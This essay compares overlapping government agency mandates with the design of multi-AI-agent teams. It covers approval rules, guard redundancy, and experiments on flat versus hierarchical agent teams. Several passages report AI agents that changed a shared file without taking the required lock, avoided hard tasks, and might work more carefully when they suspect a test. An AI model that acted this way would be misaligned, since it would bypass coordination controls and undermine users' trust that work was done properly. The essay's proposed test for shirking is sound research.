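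The user should duplicate the power to refuse for deleting, paying and publishing, because mistakes in these actions can be hard or impossible to undo. A shop can't recall an email that 20,000 customers have read, and it may never recover a payment to a thief. A wrong refusal usually causes only an hour's delay. If the email would cost $5,000 in refunds and apologies and the delay would cost $20, the wrong email is 250 times as expensive as the wrong refusal. That is well above the ratio of 81 at which requiring both approvals becomes cheapest in the example.

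Making an action reversible is often easier than adding reviewers. A shop can move deleted files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, hold a payment overnight, or send an email to ten employees before sending it to everyone. Each of these reduces the harm from a wrong approval, so fewer approvals are worth requiring.

Refusing is not always safe, though. If a new release charges customers twice, every minute without action does more damage, and restoring the old version is easy to reverse. Any one AI agent should be able to restore it alone, or to suspend a stolen password. Whether an agent can act alone should depend on whether the user can undo the result, not on how drastic the action sounds.

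### A sample mandate

A small team that maintains an online shop might have an orchestrator, two coding workers, two reviewers, and a human owner who is available during the day. The reviewers run on different models and work separately.

| Power | Who may use it | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Search the code and public documentation | Any AI agent | None |
| Draft a change on a private copy | Either coding worker, or both on the same fix | None |
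| Add a draft to the shared code | Orchestrator | Either reviewer |
| Release code to customers | Orchestrator | Both reviewers; the owner decides if they disagree |
| Restore the previous release | Any AI agent, once | None, but it must tell the owner immediately |
| Refund up to $50 | Orchestrator | Both reviewers |
| Make a larger payment or email all customers | Orchestrator | Both reviewers and the owner |
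| Permanently delete customer records or backups | Orchestrator | Both reviewers and the owner |
| Change this mandate or any permissions | Owner | None |

Only the orchestrator can send money, because two AI agents with that power might both refund the same customer. An AI agent may restore the old release once without permission, but it needs permission to do so again, so that it can't keep undoing the orchestrator's work.

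Both reviewers answer the same questions about every release, including whether it works and whether it is secure. If one were a tester and the other a security specialist, each would be the only check on its own kind of fault, like the agencies that approve a power line. A team that wants both specialists and redundancy needs two testers and two security specialists.

With the error rates from the example, the reviewers would disagree about 18 percent of releases. At ten releases a week, the owner would have to settle about two. If the owner is also wrong one time in ten, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, which approves 2.8 percent of bad releases and blocks 2.8 percent of good ones. For permanent deletion, all three must agree, which lets through one bad deletion in a thousand but blocks 27 percent of good ones. The shop can accept the blocked deletions because keeping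 old records for another week costs almost nothing, unless a customer has a legal right to have them erased by a deadline.

The mandate also needs rules for refusals and for missing or unreadable answers. A reviewer that refuses should name a test that fails or an input that produces the wrong result, and the orchestrator should run it. If a reviewer crashes or returns something unreadable, the software should treat that as a refusal. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet and Haiku returned malformed verdicts in 15 of their 540 reviews, which is often enough to matter.

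Before relying on any of these figures, the owner should test the reviewers on the shop's own work. A mixed, unlabeled set of fifty known good changes and fifty known bad ones would give a rough idea of both error rates. If the reviewers approve 20 of the bad changes and refuse only two of the good ones, the owner could rewrite the prompt to make them stricter and run the test again. If both reviewers approve the same 20 bad changes, the second catches none that the first misses, and the owner should replace one of them or review the riskiest actions in person.

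## Whether sharing a mandate leads to neglect and conflict

The owner of the online shop can write down in advance who may do what, which Congress rarely does when two agencies end up with the same task. One agency may then agree to step aside, and this may be more common than either of the outcomes critics of overlap expect, which are that each agency will leave the work to the other or that both will claim it and fight.

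### How two agencies get the same task

Jason Marisam's *Duplicative Delegations* (Administrative Law Review, 2011) examines laws that a court could reasonably read as giving the same authority to different agencies. For example, the FDA may regulate the labels on all food and drink, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives may regulate the labels on alcohol, so both have authority over the label on a bottle of wine.

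Marisam cites two political scientists, one of them Bendor, who separately concluded that little of the overlap in government is deliberate redundancy. Some of the rest comes from how Congress drafts laws. In 1990 it gave the Coast Guard power over ballast water that carries invasive species into the Great Lakes. The same law contained a savings clause, which preserves powers granted by earlier laws. The EPA therefore kept its general authority over water pollution, and both agencies could regulate the same discharge. Without the clause, Congress might have taken powers from the EPA by accident.

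Congress also tends to create agencies for one problem at a time. It made the Army Corps of Engineers responsible for rivers and harbors, and later made another agency responsible for irrigation in the West. When demand for electricity led to large dams, both agencies had a claim to oversee them.

Politics also causes overlap. In 1970 some of President Nixon's advisers wanted to put the government's ocean programs in the Department of the Interior. The Secretary of Commerce, who was close to Nixon, lobbied for them and got the new ocean agency. Its fisheries service now overlaps with Interior's Fish and Wildlife Service.

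Marisam thinks it takes less effort to let mandates overlap and stop agencies from duplicating each other's work afterwards than to prevent the overlap in advance. To prevent it, Congress would have to compare every bill with every older law, or write mandates so narrow that agencies needed a new law whenever conditions changed.

### How the government screens out duplicate work

Before issuing a rule, an agency usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments. Firms that another agency already regulates have good reason to object at this stage. For example, the Department of Transportation dropped a plan to regulate the safe transport of food after comments convinced it that its rules might duplicate or conflict with those of the FDA and the Department of Agriculture.

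The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) provides a second check. It reviews rules that would affect the economy by more than $100 million a year or interfere with another agency's work, and can send back duplicative ones. Agencies also need its approval for most requests for information from firms. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) once wanted firms to report renovation and demolition jobs that might release asbestos. OSHA dropped the idea when it learned that the EPA already collected similar reports and would share them.

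If two agencies still can't agree on which of them should do something, the president's budget office or lawyers at the Department of Justice can decide. Marisam argues that these checks work mostly by prompting agencies to settle disputes before outsiders step in, because agencies would rather settle them themselves.

There is little evidence that the checks work. Most EPA officials in one survey thought OIRA had helped coordinate their rules with those of other agencies, but 60 percent said it rarely or never helped prevent inconsistencies among the EPA's own rules. The checks also take time. OIRA normally has up to 90 days to review a rule, and a more thorough search for duplication would take longer. Marisam concludes that the government should tolerate some duplication, because removing the last of it would cost more than leaving it in place.

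### Stepping back

According to Marisam, agencies with the same authority mostly avoid duplication by not using some of that authority. The EPA, for instance, narrowed its definition of a pesticide to exclude food packaging treated with pesticides, and left the packaging to the FDA. The Federal Railroad Administration abandoned a set of workplace safety standards because OSHA already had similar ones, and said it would concentrate on matters it knew better, such as track beds and switches.

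Often each agency gives something up. At nuclear plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission protects workers from radiation, while OSHA handles other hazards there. When agencies can't divide the work cleanly, one may accept the other's findings. The Army Corps of Engineers agreed to defer, as far as the law allows, to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's view of whether a pipeline is needed, so the Corps doesn't have to study the question again.

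These examples suggest that agencies share mandates in a more orderly way than either group of critics claims, but they don't show how often this happens. They also probably make agencies look better than they are, because an agency that steps aside for another often announces it in a public notice or a signed agreement, while two agencies that both quietly ignore a problem publish nothing about it.

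In 2003, the law professor William Buzbee gave a reason to expect such gaps, in a theory he called the regulatory commons. Herders who share a pasture overgraze it because each gets the whole benefit of an extra cow but bears only part of the harm. Regulators who share a problem neglect it for a related reason. Each would bear all the expense and political trouble of acting but get only part of the credit, and if nobody acts, each gets only part of the blame. One of Buzbee's examples was urban sprawl, which many local, state and federal bodies could act on but none is clearly responsible for.

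The two accounts are compatible. Stepping back becomes neglect only if the other agency isn't doing the work. Courts have sometimes enforced this distinction. In a 1983 case, OSHA argued that it didn't have to regulate a chemical that endangered hospital workers because the matter belonged to the EPA. The judges rejected this argument because the EPA had apparently done little or nothing about the chemical. In a later case about a drilling company, the Supreme Court held that OSHA could regulate working conditions that the Coast Guard had authority over but had not regulated. But a court can help only if someone sues, and few people may have noticed a problem that two agencies ignore.

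An agency that steps back can also leave a weaker regulator in charge. In the 1970s the EPA and the Atomic Energy Commission both claimed authority over radioactive emissions from nuclear plants. The budget office arranged a deal that let the Atomic Energy Commission alone set the limits. An advocacy group sued because it considered the EPA stricter, but in 1976 the Supreme Court effectively upheld the deal. The deal avoided both duplication and a gap, but it may have led to a looser standard.

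An unused power can still be valuable later. When the Obama administration wanted stricter rules on surface mining, it gave the lead to the EPA instead of the Interior Department's mining office, which critics accused of lax enforcement. It could do this without a new law only because the two agencies' mandates already overlapped.

### More guards and less security

Neglect is harder to excuse when a second delegate was added to make something safer. After September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make the facilities less secure.

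*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarizes Sagan's three reasons why adding safeguards can make a system less safe. The first is common-cause failure. The second is shirking, in which people check less carefully because they know others are checking too. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. Some drivers go faster once they have seat belts, and a facility with twice the guards might accept more dangerous material.

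Guards can also cause security failures, because each new guard is one more person who might help thieves. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry.

Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example of shirking. It crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it, and Norman suspects they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them, though a smaller group might have missed it too.

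Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model, which Bunn (2004) examined in a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. A single guard stops an attack 75 percent of the time. Each added guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective, so two guards are each 60 percent effective and three are each 45 percent. If one successful guard is enough and the guards fail independently, two guards both fail 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 25 percent for one guard. Each further guard makes the force less effective, until with six guards none of them ever stops an attack.

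Bunn showed that the results depend heavily on the assumed rate of shirking. The table gives them for Sagan's assumption and three of Bunn's alternatives.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each keeps 85% of their effectiveness per added guard | Each keeps 95% | Each starts at 10% and gains a fifth per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
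| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

Bunn considers the first column implausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't think that the sixth guard makes the rest useless. Adding guards could make each one more effective, as in the last column. Some guards at nuclear power plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. Guards who expected to win would be more likely to stay and fight.

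A larger force can also handle a traitor better. If one of five guards sides with three attackers, the others are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 should make little difference. With enough staff, the facility can require two people wherever one person alone could cause a catastrophe.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-cause failure could make extra guards harmful. Shirking made the system inefficient and worsened the effect of common-cause failure. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. Because the simulation relies on assumptions about how people behave, it can't show how much real guards shirk.

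Bunn proposed measuring this in the exercises that American nuclear facilities already run, in which mock attackers and guards fight with laser-tag-style weapons. These exercises would give useful data on force size, but they are a weaker test of shirking, because the guards know when an exercise is happening and are probably on their best behavior.

### Autonomy and turf

Agencies often give work away, which suggests that many don't want what Niskanen assumed their heads want, a bigger budget, since that would make them eager to take on each other's work. Marisam draws here on James Q. Wilson's 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, which argued that officials care more about autonomy, meaning a set of tasks that is clearly theirs and that no rival disputes. An agency with autonomy is easier to manage, and its staff are easier to motivate. Wilson noted that the Department of Agriculture disliked running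 the food stamp program, although it brought the department a great deal of money.

Wilson's view helps explain why the same agency can neglect some tasks and fight over others. An agency that values autonomy will readily give up a task at the edge of its mandate, especially one it would have to share, but it will fight hard if a rival takes on work that the agency regards as its own.

Marisam finds that fights often start when a new technology or a new agency blurs an old boundary. For decades the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licensed hydroelectric dams, which were mostly inland, while the Department of the Interior issued permits for energy projects at sea. Then engineers learned to generate electricity from ocean waves, and both agencies claimed authority over the new projects. Developers complained about having two overseers, and senators questioned officials from both agencies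 at a hearing. A few weeks later, in April 2009, the agencies signed an agreement that the commission would license the projects and Interior would lease the seabed.

Marisam expects most disputes of this kind to end fairly soon because of pressure from Congress and the White House. A fight over natural gas prices lasted much longer. In 2006 Brian Hunter, a trader at the hedge fund Amaranth, sold large numbers of gas futures (contracts to buy or sell gas at a set price on a later date) shortly before they expired. The energy commission concluded that Hunter had deliberately pushed the price down to profit from other bets, and in 2011 it fined him $30 million. Congress had in 2005 given the commission power over manipulation of the gas market, and the commission argued that the price of futures affects what buyers pay for the gas itself.

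The futures commission had brought its own case against Hunter in 2007, but it supported Hunter's appeal against the fine because it claimed sole authority over trading in futures. In 2013 a federal appeals court agreed and overturned the fine. Hunter settled with the futures commission the next year for $750,000, one fortieth of the original fine.

Neither commission had neglected the case. To keep a rival out of its main field, the futures commission was willing to help a man it was suing. A desire for autonomy explains this more easily than a desire to grow or to punish manipulation. A 2010 law gave the two commissions 180 days to sign an agreement on their overlapping authority, but they did not sign one until January 2014.

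### When conflict is useful

Farber and O'Connell would not count every such fight as a failure. They compare conflict between agencies to criminal trials and competitive markets, where rivalry has costs but often produces a better result than agreement would. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino in 2015, for example, the FBI went to court to make Apple break into an attacker's iPhone. Defense officials worried that others could use the same techniques against the United States, and the State Department worried that governments such as China's or Egypt's could use them against their own citizens. The FBI, whose job was to solve the crime, had little reason to raise either concern.

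Their example of the prison at Guantánamo Bay is less encouraging. The State Department persuaded foreign governments to take detainees, but the law required the Secretary of Defense to certify that each release met strict security conditions. A former State Department official compared negotiating with the Pentagon to "punching a pillow", because its officials offered no counterargument and then nothing happened. President Obama eventually rebuked the Secretary of Defense in person.

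In the iPhone case, the agencies gave reasons that a decision-maker could weigh. In the other case, one side could win by doing nothing, so the dispute caused delay without producing much information. Someone must also have the power to end a conflict. The Federal Election Commission must have equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and it often deadlocks. In 2015, two of its Democratic members resorted to petitioning their own commission for new rules.

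Marisam is more skeptical of rivalry. For competition to improve agencies, Congress would have to notice and reward the better performer, but congressional committees tend to favor the agencies they oversee. Congress may even reward failure. It gave the Federal Reserve more power after the 2008 financial crisis, although critics said the Fed had contributed to the crisis and wanted to shift some of its authority elsewhere. Marisam also agrees with Ting that the threat of losing a task can discipline an agency that has no rival.

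These objections are strongest against having two agencies do the same job to see which does it better. In the best examples from Farber and O'Connell, agencies with different jobs argue over one decision. This takes much less work because neither agency repeats what the other does, and the president can learn from the argument without judging either agency's overall performance.

### The same symptoms in AI agents

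AI agents have no careers and gain nothing from a larger budget or undisputed jurisdiction, so they lack most of the motives that Buzbee and Wilson described. But a team of AI agents can still leave hard tasks undone or reverse one another's changes, because these failures can happen without a motive.

Cursor, a company that makes software for programming with AI, described in January 2026 how it had tried to get many AI agents to work on one project. In an early version, all the agents had the same role and coordinated through a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing so that no two could change it at once. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

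The locks also failed in other ways. Some agents crashed while holding a lock, some asked for a lock they already had, and some changed the file without locking it. The last failure resembles a problem Norman added to Sagan's list, in which dedicated workers prop open a locked door because it keeps them from doing their work. The agents may also have simply made a mistake.

Cursor then removed the locks. Any agent could read the shared information at any time, but the system rejected a change if the information had been updated since the agent last read it. Suppose two agents read version 7 of a task list. The first saves its change, which creates version 8. When the second tries to save, the system rejects its change, and the agent has to read version 8 and try again. Agents no longer had to wait for one another, and they still couldn't overwrite each other's changes.

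The agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. None took responsibility for a hard problem or for finishing a whole feature, and the team could work for a long time without making progress. Cursor blamed the lack of a hierarchy. The pattern looks very much like the regulatory commons.

Another possible cause is the system's rule for handling changes, if it applied to the work itself as well as to the task list. Under that rule, a change would fail if another agent updated something it depended on before it was finished. If the chance of such an update is 5 percent each minute, a change that takes two minutes succeeds about 90 percent of the time, while one that takes an hour succeeds only about 5 percent. The rule would therefore have favored small changes, even among agents that were eager to take on hard ones.

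Cursor then separated the roles. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes planners that created tasks, workers that carried them out, and a judge that decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. Hundreds of agents running at once on a single project wrote more than a million lines of code. This shows that a large team can keep producing code, though the number of lines is a poor measure of its quality. Because Cursor changed the structure, the improvement also doesn't show whether a better model would have taken on the hard tasks without being told to.

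In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a team of sixteen AI agents with no orchestrator. The agents wrote a C compiler, which turns code in the language C into instructions a computer can run. Each agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, and if two claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. This worked well while there were many separate tests to fix. But when the agents tried to compile Linux, a very large program, they all hit the same bug, and each fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. As a result, the sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have.

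Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of Linux and the new compiler handle a random selection of the files, so that different agents ran into different bugs. The project cost about $20,000 and produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build Linux. Compilers written by earlier models could not compile large real programs, so better models did reduce the programming failures. But the agents had piled up on one bug because of how the work was divided.

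*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 paper by Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues, also suggests that AI teams fail mostly for ordinary reasons. It examined records of failed jobs from several popular systems and traced roughly two fifths of the failures to how people had specified the task or designed the system, about a third to poor coordination between AI agents, and just over a fifth to inadequate checking of the results. The most common single failure was repeating a step the team had already completed. These figures are shares of the failures found, not failure rates, and the models are now old. A better model may be less likely to forget what it has done, but it still can't know about a requirement the user left out.

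Clashing instructions can even cause what looks like a turf war. For example, the shop's security worker may keep adding a check that the speed worker keeps removing. Clearer instructions are enough to stop this because neither worker is trying to gain territory.

### How to test for shirking

Still, AI agents may have learned to shirk. They learn from text written by people, including accounts of group projects in which people left the hard part to others. Their later training may also favor small changes that are sure to pass a test. Cursor's account can't settle this, because its agents had vague responsibilities and also worked alongside other agents, and either could explain their behavior.

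A proper test would remove the mechanical causes. Each AI agent would work alone on a private copy of the same hard job, with the same tools and budget, so no other agent could lock or overwrite its files. Only what the agents are told would differ. The table gives invented figures for how often an agent attempts the hardest part of the job.

| What the AI agent is told | Result if the instructions are at fault | Result if the agent shirks |
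|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other agents | 80% | 80% |
| Another agent is doing a different job | 80% | 80% |
| Another agent is doing the same job | 50% | 50% |
| Another agent is doing the same job, and the user wants a complete answer from each | 80% | 50% |

The second row checks that merely mentioning a colleague doesn't distract the agent. The third row can't identify shirking on its own, because an agent told that someone else is doing the job may sensibly conclude that the user doesn't want to pay for it twice. Ting's delegates free-ride to spare themselves effort, whereas this agent may only be trying to save the user money. In the fourth row, the user clearly asks for the hard part. If the agent still avoids it, neither saving the user money nor poor instructions is a good explanation any longer.

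A further variation could test whether the habit resembles the human one. People tend to slack less in a group when others can tell who contributed what. The researchers could tell half the agents that the user will see each agent's work separately, and the other half that the user will see only the combined result. An agent that was just following instructions should work equally hard in both cases.

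The jobs should look like ordinary work, since an AI agent that suspects a test may take more care than usual, like a guard in an announced exercise. Researchers should also record how many tokens each agent uses and which checks it runs, because an agent might attempt the hard part every time and still do it carelessly.

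## Whether AI agent teams do better under a single line of authority

Cursor changed several things at once when it gave its AI agents separate roles, so we can't tell from its account whether the chain of command helped. Researchers have since compared flat and hierarchical teams in controlled experiments, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, giving a manager the power to reject work made reports slightly worse, while in another, a company-like hierarchy doubled the score on a reading test.

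An orchestrator can divide the work, check the results and settle disputes. A team can use an orchestrator for one of these jobs and not the others. For instance, workers might claim tasks from a shared list while one AI agent decides which of two conflicting answers goes to the user. Most of the experiments change more than one of these jobs at once, which is part of the reason it is hard to tell whether a single line of authority helps.

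### Checking: a manager who can send work back

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) came closest to changing only the manager's authority. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, all AI agents, and wrote a business report about a laptop using its Amazon listing and customer reviews. The manager could send work back for revision up to twice per report in the hierarchical version, but could only comment in the flat version. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were randomly assigned to the roles. Each version of the team wrote one report on each of the 43 laptops, with the same models in the same roles.

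The same five models then graded the reports from 1 to 5. Flat teams scored 4.72 for usefulness and hierarchical teams 4.62, a small but statistically significant difference, and all five models rated the flat teams higher. Flat teams also scored slightly higher on clarity, though that result depended on which judges were included. The hierarchical teams used about 50 percent more tokens. Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which kind of team had written each one. They preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices, about what chance would produce.

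The revisions seem to have caused the difference. Writers in the hierarchical teams hedged about as much in their first drafts as the flat teams did in their reports. When the manager asked for changes, the writer typically kept 88 percent of the draft and softened its claims, so the final reports contained 53 percent more words like "may" and "could". The 11 runs in which the manager never sent anything back showed no sign of harm.

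The extra hedging may not be a fault. Each laptop had only about a dozen reviews, so "some buyers may find the fan loud" can be more accurate than "buyers find the fan loud". Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish caution from evasion by counting words.

A bigger problem is that the flat team stopped once the critic had commented, so its writer never revised anything. The experiment therefore compares first drafts with drafts that the writer often had to revise. If a critic of equal rank had asked for the same changes, the writer might have hedged just as much.

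Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should be able to reject work only when it can verify something. This is sensible advice, and their experiment supports withholding the power to reject when the manager can't verify anything. But the experiment hardly tested whether that power helps when the manager can. Software could check the hardware specifications exactly, but 85 of the 86 reports had them all right, so the manager had almost no errors to catch.

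### Checking answers that have a key

In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested teams of AI agents on questions with known answers and found a large advantage for hierarchy. In the hierarchical version, three agents titled chief executive officer, chief technology officer and chief operating officer plan how to handle a question. A drafter then answers it, sometimes with help from a reviewer and a specialist, and two more agents put the answer in the required format and check the formatting. In the flat version, nearly the same agents discuss the question as equals for up to three rounds.

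The table gives the flat team's score followed by the hierarchical team's, out of 100.

| Test | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (combining facts from several paragraphs) | 50 → 69 | 48 → 58 | 15 → 33 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (finding an answer in a passage, if there is one) | 29 → 63 | 31 → 63 | 28 → 45 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 62 → 65 | 69 → 60 | 37 → 34 |

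The hierarchy also used 46 to 79 percent fewer tokens than the flat team. The flat team sometimes did no better than a single agent. On MuSiQue, it scored 50, while a single GPT-5 mini agent scored 51 with a tenth of the tokens.

Some SQuAD 2.0 questions have no answer in the passage, and the correct response is to say so. Single agents never said so, flat teams did at most 3 percent of the time, and hierarchical teams did 19 to 37 percent of the time under their default settings. Having an agent whose job is to check answers apparently makes a team more likely to report that there is no answer, although even the hierarchical teams usually guessed.

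The scoring may also favor a team with a separate formatting stage. MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0 scores depend on how many words an answer shares with the official one, so a correct two-word answer inside a ten-word sentence scores only 33. A team that trims its answers can gain points without reasoning any better. Wang and colleagues changed the planning, the discussion and the final stage together, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from authority. On MuSR, two of the three models did worse under the hierarchy, so having an answer key doesn't guarantee that hierarchy will help.

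### Dividing the work by taking turns

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared four ways for a team to decide who does what:

- A coordinator assigns every role, and the other AI agents work at the same time.
- The agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or passes.
- The agents all announce what they plan to do, read each other's plans, and then decide.
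- The agents all decide at once, knowing only who did what on earlier tasks.

In the first test, eight copies of GPT-4.1 mini worked on difficult invented business problems, and another model graded the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1. Teams that took turns scored 0.72, and teams with a coordinator scored 0.64. Teams that announced their plans scored 0.51, and teams that decided simultaneously, which had the most autonomy, scored 0.50. In a second test with 16 agents, taking turns beat the coordinator by 12 to 14 percent with each of three stronger models.

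Near-total autonomy probably failed because agents that can't see what the others are doing may all choose the same role. The turn-taking team's advantage over the coordinator is harder to interpret, because its agents could read finished work, while the coordinator's workers all started at once and couldn't. A coordinator that gave out tasks one at a time, after reading each result, might have done equally well. The turn-taking team was also under some outside control, since someone else had fixed the order. Taking turns is also slow, because the last of 16 agents has to wait for the other 15.

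Dochkina argues that only strong models benefit from choosing their own roles. In another test with eight agents, free choice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.57 to 0.59 but lowered GLM-5's from 0.57 to 0.52. Two models are not much evidence for a capability threshold. GLM-5 was also one of the three models that did better taking turns than under a coordinator, so it could choose roles well enough once it saw what the others had done.

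### Dividing the work: the task matters more than the boss

The broadest comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (not the Kim and colleagues who measured correlated errors). They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task and graded whether they got each task right. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. A whole team had the same step limit as a single agent, so each member got fewer steps.

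The table gives the average change in success compared with a single AI agent, for three of the team types and five of the tasks. The "no contact" teams simply joined their members' answers.

| Task | No contact | With an orchestrator | Peers who discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −3% | −5% |
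| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Whether a task can be divided matters far more here than whether an orchestrator or a group of peers divides it. The two arrangements never differ by more than about nine points, while the effect of having an orchestrator varies by 131 points between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read a company's official filings while another reads the news. Crafting an item in Minecraft is harder to divide, because an agent has to look up the recipe, move the materials and make the item, in that order. In one Minecraft run, the orchestrator assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, which left a third to do the only necessary work.

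Adding agents also tended to worsen results once a single agent could succeed on more than about 45 percent of tasks. Today's models are stronger than the ones in this study, so they probably exceed that threshold on more of these tasks. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives similar advice and describes developers who spent months building elaborate teams of agents before finding that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well.

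Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams without contact and 4.4 in teams with an orchestrator. This sounds like strong evidence for central checking, and in principle an orchestrator could help a great deal. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) works out a simple case in which *n* agents each do a separate part of a job, any uncaught error spoils the whole, and errors are independent. If each agent errs with probability *p*, the team fails with probability

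1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*,

which is at most *np*. If the orchestrator catches a share *d* of the errors, *p* falls to *p*(1 − *d*). Four agents that each err 5 percent of the time would together fail 19 percent of the time, or 5 percent if the orchestrator caught three errors out of four.

The 17.2 figure estimates, from the tokens in the teams' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that teams failed 17.2 times as often, which would be impossible because single agents failed on about 53 percent of tasks. Measured by failed tasks, errors grew by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the growth of errors didn't significantly predict how well a team did.

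### A thousand agents proving one theorem

Anthropic has used a hierarchy on a much larger scale. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and four co-authors, 2026) describes how 1,000 AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One agent led the 999 others, who were its helpers. The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. The agents had no other guidance on how to organize.

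The team started with 60 statements to prove, or one for every 16 or 17 helpers, so the lead had to break them into smaller pieces to keep everyone busy. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in a common database that could handle many changes at once. They submitted proofs to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them.

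The lead can't have managed all this personally. If every helper had asked one question during the run, the lead would have had to answer about 35 an hour. The helpers presumably did much of their coordinating through the database, and the proof checker did most of the checking. There was also less need to settle disputes, since the checker either accepts a proof or rejects it.

The new run completed the proof in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's first version, published in September, had taken dozens of agents 11 days. The new run used a third as many output tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long.

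This comparison doesn't show that the hierarchy was responsible, because the new team also used a newer model and began with a list of milestones and 47 results proved in the earlier run. Nobody ran 1,000 agents without a lead for comparison. The earlier project does show that shared records are important. According to Martin, its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work, and a platform showing which pieces were still unproved solved the problem.

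A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but someone also has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Anthropic explains that in the September project, the agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves and checked one another's. In November they received the 60 main statements ready-made.

### Settling disputes: the flag game

Researchers have tested dispute resolution less than the other two jobs, although AI agents seem to need help with it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other like tools, with a defined request and result, but have trouble when they must interact as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

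The nearest thing to a test of this is a game described in *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026). Each AI agent was given only a small piece of a country's flag, and the agents had to work out the country by talking to each other. In the basic version, software repeatedly picked one agent to speak and another to listen, and agents remembered up to eight messages.

For teams of GPT-4o copies, accuracy rose with team size up to 16 agents and then fell. Small teams sometimes agreed on the wrong country, which large teams rarely did, but large teams often split into two camps. In one game with the French flag, a team of 16 settled on France, while a team of 64 split between France and Peru. Peru's flag has red and white stripes, so a piece without any blue can fit either flag.

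As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose one piece in four clearly identifies the right country and one in 20 seems to identify a rival.

| Agents | Chance that nobody has a piece proving the truth | Chance that somebody has a piece pointing to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 19% |
| 16 | 1% | 56% |
| 64 | almost none | 96% |

Agents rarely change their minds once they have a piece of information that seems decisive. When a team has such agents on both sides, each side keeps winning over undecided agents. This explains why teams split, but not why bigger teams are less accurate, since they also have more agents that have seen the truth. To reproduce the drop in accuracy, Pavlova and Tanaka also had to assume that undecided agents lean toward the rival.

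In an interview for *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* (Engelland, 2026), Pavlova compared the split to a large crowd in which people talk mostly to those who already agree with them. That may happen in real networks, but the basic game chose speakers and listeners at random, so the split can occur without this pattern.

A manager could end a split by choosing a side. In another version of the game, a manager read the reports of eight agents without seeing any piece of the flag. With the same agents reporting to them, GPT-5.4 managers were right 57 percent of the time and GPT-4o managers about 48 percent. The published comparison of managers covers only teams of eight, not the teams of 64 in which deadlock was common.

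Ending a split is not always an improvement. Pavlova and Tanaka point out that if a divided team comes to agree on a false answer, it loses the right answer that some members still held and has no way to correct itself. An orchestrator that settles a dispute should therefore tell the user how the team divided, especially if the next step is hard to undo. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about working systems from the game, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

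### Why the results disagree

The type of task explains a good deal of the difference in results. Financial research is easy to divide among agents, unlike crafting an item. A reviewer can check an answer against a passage, but can only offer an opinion on whether a laptop report is strategic enough. Model strength also matters, though the evidence is mixed. Stronger models may need less direction, but they also leave less room for a team to improve on a single agent.

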